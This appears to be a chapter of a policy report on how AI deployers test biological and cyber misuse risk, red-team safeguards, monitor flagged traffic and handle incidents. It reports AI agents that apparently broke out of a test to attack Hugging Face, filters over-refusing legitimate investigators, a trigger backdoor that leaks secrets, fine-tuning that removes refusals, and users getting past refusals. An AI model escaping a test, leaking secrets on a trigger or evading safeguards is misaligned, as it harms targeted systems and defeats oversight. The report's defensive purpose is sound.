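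### Common errors

Perhaps the most tempting mistake is to test the bare model instead of the product, because the bare model is easier to test and other people's results for it are easy to find. The start-up's customers get the model with a literature search and a set of filters, which may make it more capable, better protected, or both. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends testing a model again once it is part of a finished system. Another mistake is to test the product with a few clumsy questions and conclude that it can't help an attacker, who would spend weeks learning how to use it.

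Some firms will copy the maker's conclusion when they should use its evidence. A maker may report that its model falls below its own threshold for serious biological risk. The maker chose that threshold and judged the remaining risk acceptable given its own safeguards and customers. That finding doesn't mean the model gives attackers no help, and it can't cover a tool that a start-up added six months later. The start-up can reuse the maker's test results, provided it explains why they still apply to its product.

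Other firms do a careful assessment but never revisit it, even when the maker replaces the model behind the API, they add a tool or a new group of customers, or someone publishes a way round the safeguards. The baseline changes too. If a more capable open-weight model appears, the product's marginal risk may fall. New evidence of misuse of the reference model could make the earlier comparison look too optimistic.

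The EU's code asks makers to run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by time, computing power, user access or what the model can do. A deployer can do the same on a smaller scale. The start-up might repeat its 800 questions whenever the maker changes the model or the start-up adds a tool, and reread its threat profiles every six months. It should also name the person responsible for these checks, because the maker's notice of a new model version will otherwise go to an engineer who has never seen the assessment.

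## Testing for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and the expertise it takes

A deployer that can't rely on the maker's tests, or on a comparison between its product and another model, has to do more testing itself or hire someone who can. Chemical and biological tests range from written questions, which an engineer can put to a model in an afternoon, to laboratory trials that take months and cost nearly $2 million. Cyber tests are easier to score because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. Most firms could run the cheaper tests, but these become less informative as models improve, and the better tests need specialists whom few deployers employ.

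### Question sets

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says a benchmark on chemical and biological misuse usually needs hundreds or thousands of questions to cover the field. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers instantly. But if each question has four options, guessing scores 25% on average, and a model can do better by ruling out obviously wrong options without knowing the right answer. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to write wrong answers that look plausible. Open-ended questions are closer to what a real user would ask, but an expert or another AI model must judge the answers, and AI judges make mistakes.

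Running a benchmark costs little beyond the model's usage fees, but writing one is expensive. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical problems in virus research, at about $0.4 million. It puts the cost of LAB-Bench, which covers biology research more broadly, at $2.9 million. A deployer would normally use an existing benchmark, though the owners of the most sensitive questions may not share them with everyone.

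Benchmarks are best at ruling out models that fail even the easy questions, but leading models now rarely fail those questions. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. A high score doesn't prove that the model would help someone succeed in a laboratory, and the comparison is fair only if the experts had their usual tools and a good reason to try hard.

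Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although a group of harder ones still separates newer models from older ones. They used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. In the simplest version of this theory, the information a question gives about a model is p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question that the model gets right half the time gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that it gets right 98% of the time gives 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02, so a firm would need about 13 of these to learn as much as it would from one harder question. A deployer that can choose its questions should therefore use ones that similar models get right about half the time.

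### Marked tasks and expert probing

A firm can also give the model a task, such as explaining why an experiment failed or writing a complete laboratory procedure. Experts then mark the result against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests marking for accuracy, completeness and whether the advice would work in practice, with partial credit for partly correct answers. The task should involve a harmless substance or organism that takes similar skills to handle as a dangerous one, so that the test doesn't produce instructions for making a weapon.

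Most of the cost is experts' time. Suppose the laboratory start-up writes 50 tasks and runs each one three times on its assistant and three times on a reference model, producing 300 answers. If two experts each spend 20 minutes on every answer, the marking takes 200 hours, or $30,000 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. The start-up could save money by letting an AI model do most of the marking and having the experts check a sample. The experts shouldn't know which system wrote which answer.

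Marked tasks can show whether the model's advice is good, but not whether a beginner would understand it, notice an error in it or have the manual skill to follow it. The institute therefore recommends checking experts' marks, where possible, against what people achieved with the same kind of advice.

In expert probing, specialists question the model freely, as a malicious user might, and follow up on anything worrying. They may find dangers that no one thought to put in a question set. A few specialists can do this in days, so it is the most realistic option for a small firm. But the results depend heavily on who does the probing. An experienced virologist will notice a wrong answer and correct the model, so the session may make the model seem more useful to an amateur than it is.

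Experts also disagree. One remedy is the Delphi method, in which they give their judgments separately, see an anonymous summary of the others' judgments, and then revise their own. The firm should record where they still disagree and treat the transcripts as sensitive.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't. Researchers assign participants to groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance in skill or enthusiasm. The participants may work on a computer, plan a whole scenario on paper, or do real laboratory work.

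The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises choosing participants who resemble the attacker in the threat profile. It recommends giving them a short skills test at the start, because people are bad at rating their own skill. The two groups must not share information. Researchers should look closely at the best performers, since a model that helps most people only a little could still make a few of them dangerous.

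*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind done entirely on computers, using eight sets of tasks relevant to biological security. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had results from experts using the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

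The models often did better alone than when novices used them, because the novices didn't draw on the models' full abilities. This is somewhat reassuring for small deployers, since testing a model alone is much cheaper than recruiting people. For work on a computer, testing the model alone will also often give a more cautious estimate of the risk, but it doesn't work for physical tasks.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

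*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far. For eight weeks from June 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a biology laboratory in Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

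The five tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid accurately to producing a harmless virus. Three of them, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, formed the core sequence, a simplified version of how scientists build a virus from its genetic code. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out the method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

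Four of the people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed before the results came out had predicted 27% with models and 12% without.

So few people succeeded that the main result is compatible with very different effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Models might have cut a novice's chances to a quarter or more than doubled them. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The formula from the start-up's comparison with a reference model shows how large a trial would have to be to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%:

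(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 320 people in each group.

This is about four times the size of the actual trial.

Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

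Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance. But it uses much more of the data, and modest help seems a better reading of the trial than no help.

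The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial, and its members would presumably welcome a reassuring result. But the Forum had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

### What has changed since the trial

The participants used models from mid-2025, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

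Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the conversations and laboratory notebooks to see how much of the failure was due to bad advice. They looked at the DNA task, in which 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded.

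The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count. If bad advice was much of the problem, better models could remove it, but they can't easily supply manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

The 41% figure is also hard to interpret, because people who got the earlier choices right may have been better at laboratory work anyway. SecureBio, which did the analysis with the research organisation RAND, tests models for AI companies, so it has some interest in showing that more tests are needed. Still, the finding is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to a product built on a 2026 model. No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public yet.

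The trial is a poor match for the laboratory start-up in other ways. Its participants had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques, while the start-up's threat profile describes someone with some training in biology. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Hong and colleagues also warn against applying their result to models with extra tools, such as easier interfaces or links to laboratory automation, which a start-up of this kind would add.

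Success was probably also easier in the trial than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified the DNA task and let people work on each task separately. Someone working in secret would have to find the equipment and materials and then make every stage work together.

Even a reliable measure of uplift does not measure risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only their opinion, and they had overestimated the effect in the first trial, but it is reasonable to expect risk to rise less than uplift because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

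Four leading models came out while the trial was running. METR suggests holding such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that makers run before each release. This approach assumes the maker can tighten its safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. The maker can do that for the start-up's closed model, but nobody can recall the open-weight model that the hosting company has downloaded.

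### Cyber tests

A capture-the-flag exercise is the simplest cyber test. The evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a computer with a deliberate security weakness. The model gets ordinary software tools and has to break in to read the flag. A program can check the answer, so no expert has to judge it. Many exercises are free, and a competent security engineer can run them. However, the model may have seen published solutions in its training data or be able to find them with its search tool, so a firm needs some unpublished exercises to get a fair result.

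Tests of vulnerability finding are closer to real attacks. The model gets software and has to find a flaw and show that it is real. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests short code samples as an easier first test, since a model that fails on these is unlikely to manage a large program. Tests on real software are more realistic, but the model may discover an unknown flaw. The evaluator then has to report it privately to the software's maintainers and keep it secret until they have fixed it.

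A cyber range, such as those the UK's AI Security Institute uses, is a simulated network of several computers. The model must work through the network towards a goal, and the evaluator counts how many steps it completes. This shows whether the model can sustain a long attack and recover from mistakes, which a short exercise can't show. Specialists need a long time to build a range. The results depend on how much time and computing power the model gets, so a score means little without those figures. An undefended range is also easier to attack than a company with an alert security team.

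Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range. In The Irish Times, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Steph Guerra of RAND points out that researchers can't test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a biological weapon.

Cyber uplift studies also involve human participants. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that the UK institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, half of whom used AI, attempted three simulated attacks. AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest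 attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technically skilled participants' by 5. AI helped novices most with the opening questions, which may have given them the basic skills or the motivation to continue.

Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three more messages to get past a refusal or get an answer. The study therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas the 2025 biology trial had the filters switched off. Firms that compare the two results should allow for this difference.

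The cyber study has also aged quickly, as its models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. The Irish Times reports that about 700 OpenAI agents worked together without a human directing them in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The security firm's agent works largely by itself, so the firm would learn more from testing what the agent can do alone. The break-in began in a test, so the firm also needs someone who can cut a test system off from the internet and check that it stays cut off.

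A good score on these tests doesn't show whether the security firm's agent is dangerous in the setting where it is used. A penetration tester and a criminal look for the same weaknesses and exploit them with the same commands, but the tester has the owner's permission, which can't be seen from the commands alone. The firm should therefore also test whether the agent keeps to its permitted targets, for instance by putting a forbidden machine on the simulated network.

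### The people a test needs

Chemical and biological tests need scientists who have done similar work, because written procedures leave out much of what experienced people know. Their fields are narrow, so the start-up may employ excellent protein chemists who have never worked with a virus. A scientist can judge whether an answer is correct, but it may take a security specialist to judge whether it would matter to an attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considers a panel most valuable when it has both kinds of knowledge.

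Getting full performance out of a model is a separate skill. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. An evaluator without this skill may underestimate what a model can do.

Firms can easily leave statisticians out of the testing budget. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group to complete the core sequence, but the actual figure was about a third of that. Their team was careful and had a pilot study, so a start-up that tests twenty people is unlikely to estimate better. A statistician can at least tell the firm beforehand what size of effect its test could detect.

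Governments know things that none of these people can supply, such as which groups have tried to make a weapon and where they got stuck. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants companies to contribute what they know about the models and government agencies to contribute what they know about attackers. Some of that information is classified. In the United States, a company can get clearance to receive it only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company. A ten-person start-up will rarely find a sponsor, so it has to work from public descriptions of attackers or hire an evaluator with better access. Export controls and rules on dangerous research may also limit what it can send to an evaluator abroad.

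### Cost and supply

The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work. METR says the main obstacle to further trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially organisers, rather than money. Organisers have to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit participants and keep a laboratory running for weeks. Someone who helped to run the trial wrote METR's article, which advertises jobs with Active Site, the organisation behind the trial. He has an interest in more trials, but also direct experience of what delayed this one.

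Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so it makes sense to share them. Once researchers have recruited the participants, adding another AI model is fairly simple. METR proposes that AI companies pool their money or that government institutes run the trials. Smaller firms could do something similar. For example, five start-ups selling AI laboratory assistants could jointly pay for one study of how much a literature search adds, and each would then only have to examine what is specific to its own product.

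The Irish Times names SecureBio and Red Queen Bio as outside biology evaluators that AI developers often use. Their known customers are some of the world's richest companies, and a start-up would be competing with them for the experts' time. Public figures on what a small deployer would pay are hard to find, but the $30,000 in the marking example is a rough guide to the cost of a modest set of tasks, excluding the cost of writing them.

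Cybersecurity has a much larger supply of experts, because companies have paid for penetration tests for decades. But penetration testers usually check whether outsiders can break into a client's system. Testing how well an AI agent can break into other systems takes some of the same knowledge, but it also takes experience working with AI models, which fewer testers have.

The bank, the start-up and the hosting company are in quite different positions:

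| Firm | Can do itself | Can buy | Has to get from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Cyber exercises with its own security team; statistics | Specialist cyber testing | The maker's chemical and biological results |
| Laboratory start-up | Question sets; tasks on harmless subjects, marked by its own biologists | Expert probing; help with threat profiles and statistics | Laboratory trials; classified information about attackers |
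| Hosting company | Question sets before and after fine-tuning | Chemists and biologists to mark tasks; cyber exercises | The model card and independent research, if there is any |

The bank can most easily afford testing but needs it least. The security firm already employs people who can run most of the cyber tests, but they also built the agent and want to sell its services, so the firm should ask an outsider to check the results.

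### Whether testing the changes is enough

Most deployers can't run a laboratory trial or assemble a panel of virologists with security experience. Arguably they don't have to, because the maker has already tested the model and deployers need only test their own changes.

This works well for many firms. The bank made no important changes. An engineer at the hosting company can compare the fine-tuned model with the original in a few days, if the questions are hard enough to reveal a difference.

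But the reply holds only if someone has tested the original model properly and the test can detect the change. Suppose the start-up's underlying model already answers 97% of a question set correctly. Adding a tool can raise the score by at most 3 percentage points, even if the tool makes a large difference in a laboratory. The start-up would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the tool was harmless. Harder questions would help, but writing them takes experts.

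Some changes to a product won't affect its score on any set of written questions. Suppose the start-up adds a camera so that its assistant can watch someone at the bench and correct their technique. The participants in the 2025 trial found video more helpful than any single AI model, so this might help a beginner more than better written answers would, but the assistant's score on written questions wouldn't change. The model's maker can't test tools that don't exist when it releases the model, and METR expects outside firms to take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

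The start-up could run a small study of the camera with a harmless task. If 40% of people succeeded without the camera, a study with 15 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the camera raised success to about 85%, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends being cautious when test results conflict and leaving a margin for the extra time and resources that a real attacker may have. If 30 volunteers showed little improvement over a weekend, that result wouldn't leave much margin for an attacker with more of both.

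Most deployers can't run the full range of tests, and most don't need to. The difficult cases are the few firms that add something new to a leading model in a dangerous field, because the maker's results don't cover the addition and the firm can't afford to test it fully. The start-up could pay specialists to probe the camera feature for a few days. If the specialists were worried or unsure, it could offer the feature only to laboratories whose identity and work it had checked.

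## Choosing, testing and monitoring safeguards

Besides testing what a product can do for an attacker, the deployer has to choose safeguards, check that they work in the finished product and watch for misuse after launch. How much of this safeguard work it must do itself depends mainly on who runs the model.

### What a deployer inherits

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, covers five practices. Two shape the model, by removing dangerous material from its training data and by training it afterwards to behave safely. Two others, monitoring and access control, operate while people use the model. The fifth, testing before release, helps the maker decide how to release the model and which safeguards it needs.

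The laboratory start-up benefits from the maker's training and monitoring, while the hosting company gets only the safeguards built into the weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper of October 2026 in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise firms that run open-weight models. Both companies earn money from such firms, so they have an interest in presenting the risks as manageable. Their advice is still probably stricter than many small firms' current practice.

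A firm should establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can show that the downloaded file is the one its publisher released. If there is no signature, the firm should record the file's integrity as an open risk. Behavioural tests can't replace this check. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model output a project's passwords and keys only when its input contained a particular trigger, so tests without that trigger would have found nothing wrong.

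However, a signature doesn't show that the publisher's version is safe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined small modified models on Hugging Face, including some trained on harmful data or altered to remove refusals, and some of their model cards had no safety notes. The hosting company should therefore start from the original maker's release unless it has a good reason to use someone else's modified copy.

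### How modification weakens safeguards

According to Microsoft and NVIDIA, fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. A firm that tests only its performance on those tasks won't detect the weakened protections.

In early research, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safeguards, though less than training on harmful data does. The models of that time are long out of date, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later studies with the same finding. It also cites two possible explanations. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, and it may depend on a small share of the model's parameters, so a small change could undo it.

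Further training can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. *SafeTune* (2026) trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. But on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share it failed to refuse more than tripled, from 13% to 42.5%.

The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its weights directly. One method took about three seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0%, which recovered half of the loss. In a separate run at full strength, the same method made the refusal rate fall to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%, so a firm that repairs its model this way has to test it again.

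Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the general models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

The size of fine-tuning's effect on safety is also hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly different safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety questions with nonsense, which automated judges couldn't score reliably. The conclusion could change with the choice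 of benchmark or judge.

The hosting company should test its own model before and after fine-tuning rather than assume that the refusal rate has fallen by 30 percentage points, or not at all. It should repeat the tests several times with at least two sets of questions, and have a person read a sample of the answers. A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk of catastrophe, because a small medical model may contain too little information about weapons to help an attacker, even if it rarely refuses. The drop matters much more in a model that contains that information.

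### Adding safeguards to the product

The simplest step for a start-up is to leave the model maker's protections on. An engineer may want to turn off an optional filter because it slows the product down or annoys customers, but should need approval from someone responsible for preventing misuse. If the maker's API accepts an anonymous identifier for each end user, the start-up should send one so that the maker can act against one suspicious person without suspending the start-up's whole account.

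The next safeguards are filters, which check the user's request (input filters) or the model's answer (output filters). The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways to build them. The quickest is to give a general-purpose model written instructions on what to flag. A firm can also train a classifier, a smaller program that sorts text into categories, on examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests. A third method, the linear probe, looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. Only the hosting company can see that activity, because it runs the model, so the start-up can't use probes.

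Using both kinds of filter helps because each can catch some misuse that the other misses. If an input filter on its own stops 90% of harmful requests and an output filter on its own stops 80% of harmful answers, together they stop 98%, provided their failures are unrelated. Often they are related, because a request disguised well enough to get past one filter may also produce an answer that gets past the other. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a broader version of this strategy, in which AI developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure matters less.

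Limits on tools and users don't depend on recognising a dangerous question. It is safer for the security firm to enforce its list of permitted targets in the network settings, where nothing the agent writes can change it, than in the agent's instructions, which someone might persuade the agent to ignore. The start-up can keep a protein-design tool switched off for each account until it has verified the customer.

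Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend such controls partly because firms can update them quickly when a new threat appears, whereas retraining a model may take too long.

### Red-teaming the finished product

Deployers should not assume that these safeguards work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that technical safeguards don't reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context, and that there is limited evidence of how well they work in real use.

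The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving a red team a clear goal, a way to measure success and a reason to try hard. The team's members should be independent and know at least as much about the product as an attacker could find out. A red team usually has less time than a determined attacker. The firm can compensate by splitting a hard task into parts or giving the team extra access.

As in capability tests, the task can be harmless. The start-up could temporarily set its filters to block a harmless laboratory technique, then ask the team to get correct instructions for it. With the maker's permission, the team should also try the same task with the safeguards off. If it fails even then, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and failing with the safeguards on is not evidence that the filters work.

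Firms often test a filter on too few requests. If it catches 95 of 100 harmful ones, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 89% to 98%. Showing that it rarely flags harmless requests takes a much larger test. A firm would need to test about 3,000 harmless requests with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The test requests should resemble what its customers ask, because a filter that never flags questions about cooking may still often flag harmless questions about virology.

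### Residual risk and the decision to launch

A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests can remove less than 95% of the risk, because an attacker can try more than once. If each request has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, someone who sends 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). If the firm closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 14% (1 − 0.95^3), but an attacker who can open seven accounts raises it to 66% (1 − 0.95^21). Checks on new customers that make it harder to open several accounts can therefore reduce the risk more than a slightly better filter.

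This calculation is only a rough guide. Attackers learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed, but one answer is rarely enough for an attack.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, set out a more complete method for a hypothetical model maker. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The maker then uses that estimate in a mathematical model of how much its assistant helps attackers, and argues from the result that the remaining risk is low. A small deployer would have to guess many of the inputs, but it can still record how many hours or days the red team needed, or that two specialists failed after a week, which is more useful than recording only that the filter passed.

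The firm should decide before the test what result would stop the launch. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that thresholds on measured safeguards make launch decisions more transparent. Thresholds also make it harder to explain away a bad result just before launch.

If the residual risk is too high, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests adding safeguards, taking more time to measure the risk or releasing the product to fewer people. It also recommends leaving a margin for attackers' extra time and resources. This margin should also allow for what attackers learn after launch, and should be larger when the possible harm is severe or the risk estimate is uncertain.

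The start-up could offer its camera feature to ten known laboratories for three months. The trial would show how often the filters interrupt legitimate work, but it would be a poor test of how they cope with an attacker, because the ten laboratories probably wouldn't include one. Whoever approves the full launch should write down the reasons, and ideally shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

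### The monitoring load

Attacks are so rare that even an accurate filter will produce mostly false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, a hosting company handles one million requests a day, one of which is malicious. Its filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, so it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and, on most days, one correct alarm.

The filter will probably catch the malicious request, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the review takes about 83 hours a day, or ten people working full days. Covering weekends as well would take about fifteen staff on 40-hour weeks.

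A more sensitive filter could easily make this worse. Suppose it caught 99% of malicious requests but wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones. The company would catch one more malicious request every 25 days, and its reviewers would have to read 100,000 more false alarms to find it.

The original figures are also optimistic. *FinGuard* (2026) compared several safety filters on eight general benchmarks using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful text a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The filters' average scores ranged from about 72 to 87 out of 100. The invented filter would score 97 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Benchmarks contain more borderline requests than ordinary traffic does, so a real service should see fewer false alarms than these scores suggest, but a firm would be unwise to plan for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%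 without measuring it.

Two-stage review saves the most time. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests scanning with cheap automated methods and then having people check the results. Between these steps, the hosting company could add a slower, more expensive model that reads the whole conversation behind each flag. If this model passes on 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the false alarms, people have 50 false alarms to read, which takes about four hours. The chance of catching the malicious request falls only from 95% to about 90%. People will have more than 50 false alarms to read if the second model flags the same innocent questions as the first.

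Verifying customers makes reviews faster. Suppose 40 of the 50 false alarms come from customers whose identity and work the company has verified. A reviewer might need one minute to see that a question fits such a customer's project, which would cut the total review time to an hour and a half. The reviewer still has to check these alarms, because someone may have stolen the customer's password.

The maker of a closed model can also help, since it sees similar requests through other firms' products. Suppose the model's maker warns a deployer of the same size about 10,000 requests a day that resemble earlier abuse, and that these include half of all malicious requests. The filter will produce about ten false alarms from this group. About one in 22 of the group's flags will be genuine, compared with about one in 1,050 without the warnings. The firm can send these flags straight to a person and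 put the remaining flags through the second model.

| Method | False alarms people read each day | Review time each day | Chance of catching the malicious request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then people | 1,000 | 83 hours | 95% |
| Filter, second model, then people | 50 | 4 hours | 90% |
| The same, with verified users | 50 | 1.5 hours | 90% |
| The same, with the maker's warnings | 60 | 2.3 hours | 93% |

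The start-up has much less traffic but a harder problem, because nearly all its customers ask about biology. If it gets 10,000 requests a day and its filter wrongly flags 5% of them, it has 500 false alarms a day, half as many as the hosting company has with 100 times the traffic.

The two stages also work at different speeds. A filter can block an answer immediately, while a person decides later whether to close the account. If nobody reads the flag for three days, the attacker can keep trying during that time.

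### Privacy and lost legitimate use

Almost everyone whose conversation a reviewer reads has done nothing wrong. At 1,000 false alarms a day, the hosting company's staff would read 365,000 harmless conversations a year. Two-stage review cuts this to about 18,000. The company can also hide the user's name until a reviewer decides the request is suspicious. It should tell customers that people may read flagged conversations. Some customers will leave anyway, particularly research groups with unpublished results.

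Deleting conversation records quickly protects customers and limits what a thief could steal. But it makes slow patterns harder to detect, such as someone asking one worrying question a month. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary conversations after a few weeks and keep flagged ones longer, with access limited to a few staff.

Filters also stop useful work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading Claude models wrongly classified the investigators' analysis as an attack and blocked it. This slowed the investigators down, and they switched to open-weight models, whose makers couldn't monitor how they were used. The start-up's customers could also switch to such models if its filters keep refusing ordinary questions.

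A deployer should measure refusals of legitimate requests as carefully as refusals of harmful ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now tests models with both kinds of request in a safety index. A deployer can also offer a quick appeal, so that a blocked researcher can explain the project to a person.

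### Responding to an incident

The start-up can see information about a suspicious user that the model's maker can't, including the user's name, institution, payment details and stated project. It may also hold laboratory files that its assistant never sends to the model. If a customer who signed up to study cheese cultures starts asking about the stability of a toxin, the maker sees a plausible scientific question, and only the start-up can see that it doesn't fit the customer's project.

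The maker can see whether similar requests are coming through other products, and it may recognise a pattern from earlier cases. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* discusses Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models. The report includes several cases of biological research that could have served harmful purposes. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, strengthened its defences and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities and industry partners. This is good evidence that monitoring can catch such activity, but it doesn't show how many cases Anthropic missed, because the report covers only those the company found.

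The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises firms to decide in advance who is responsible for responding to misuse, and to consider practising. For the start-up, this means naming someone who can suspend an account on a Sunday night. That person should block further access, save the records and find out what the user obtained. Several others may then need a report:

- **The model's maker** can look for the same person elsewhere and repair a weakness in the model. Some contracts, such as OpenAI's trusted access terms, require the deployer to report suspected misuse immediately.
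- **The police or security services** should hear at once if someone seems to be preparing an attack. The start-up shouldn't confront the user or wait until it is certain.
- **The owner of a targeted system** needs to know quickly if someone has turned the security firm's agent against it.
- **Regulators** may have to be told, depending on the country and on whether the incident exposed personal data.
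- **Incident databases and other firms** can learn from an account that leaves out personal details and anything that would help an attacker repeat the misuse.

The last group is the easiest to neglect. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement for its member companies to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A ten-person start-up is not a member, so anything it discovers will reach the others only if the model's maker passes it on.

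A company that hosts an open-weight model has fewer outside parties to turn to for help. The model's developer can do little more than warn other users and fix the next version. If the problem came from a tampered copy, the site that distributes that copy can remove it.

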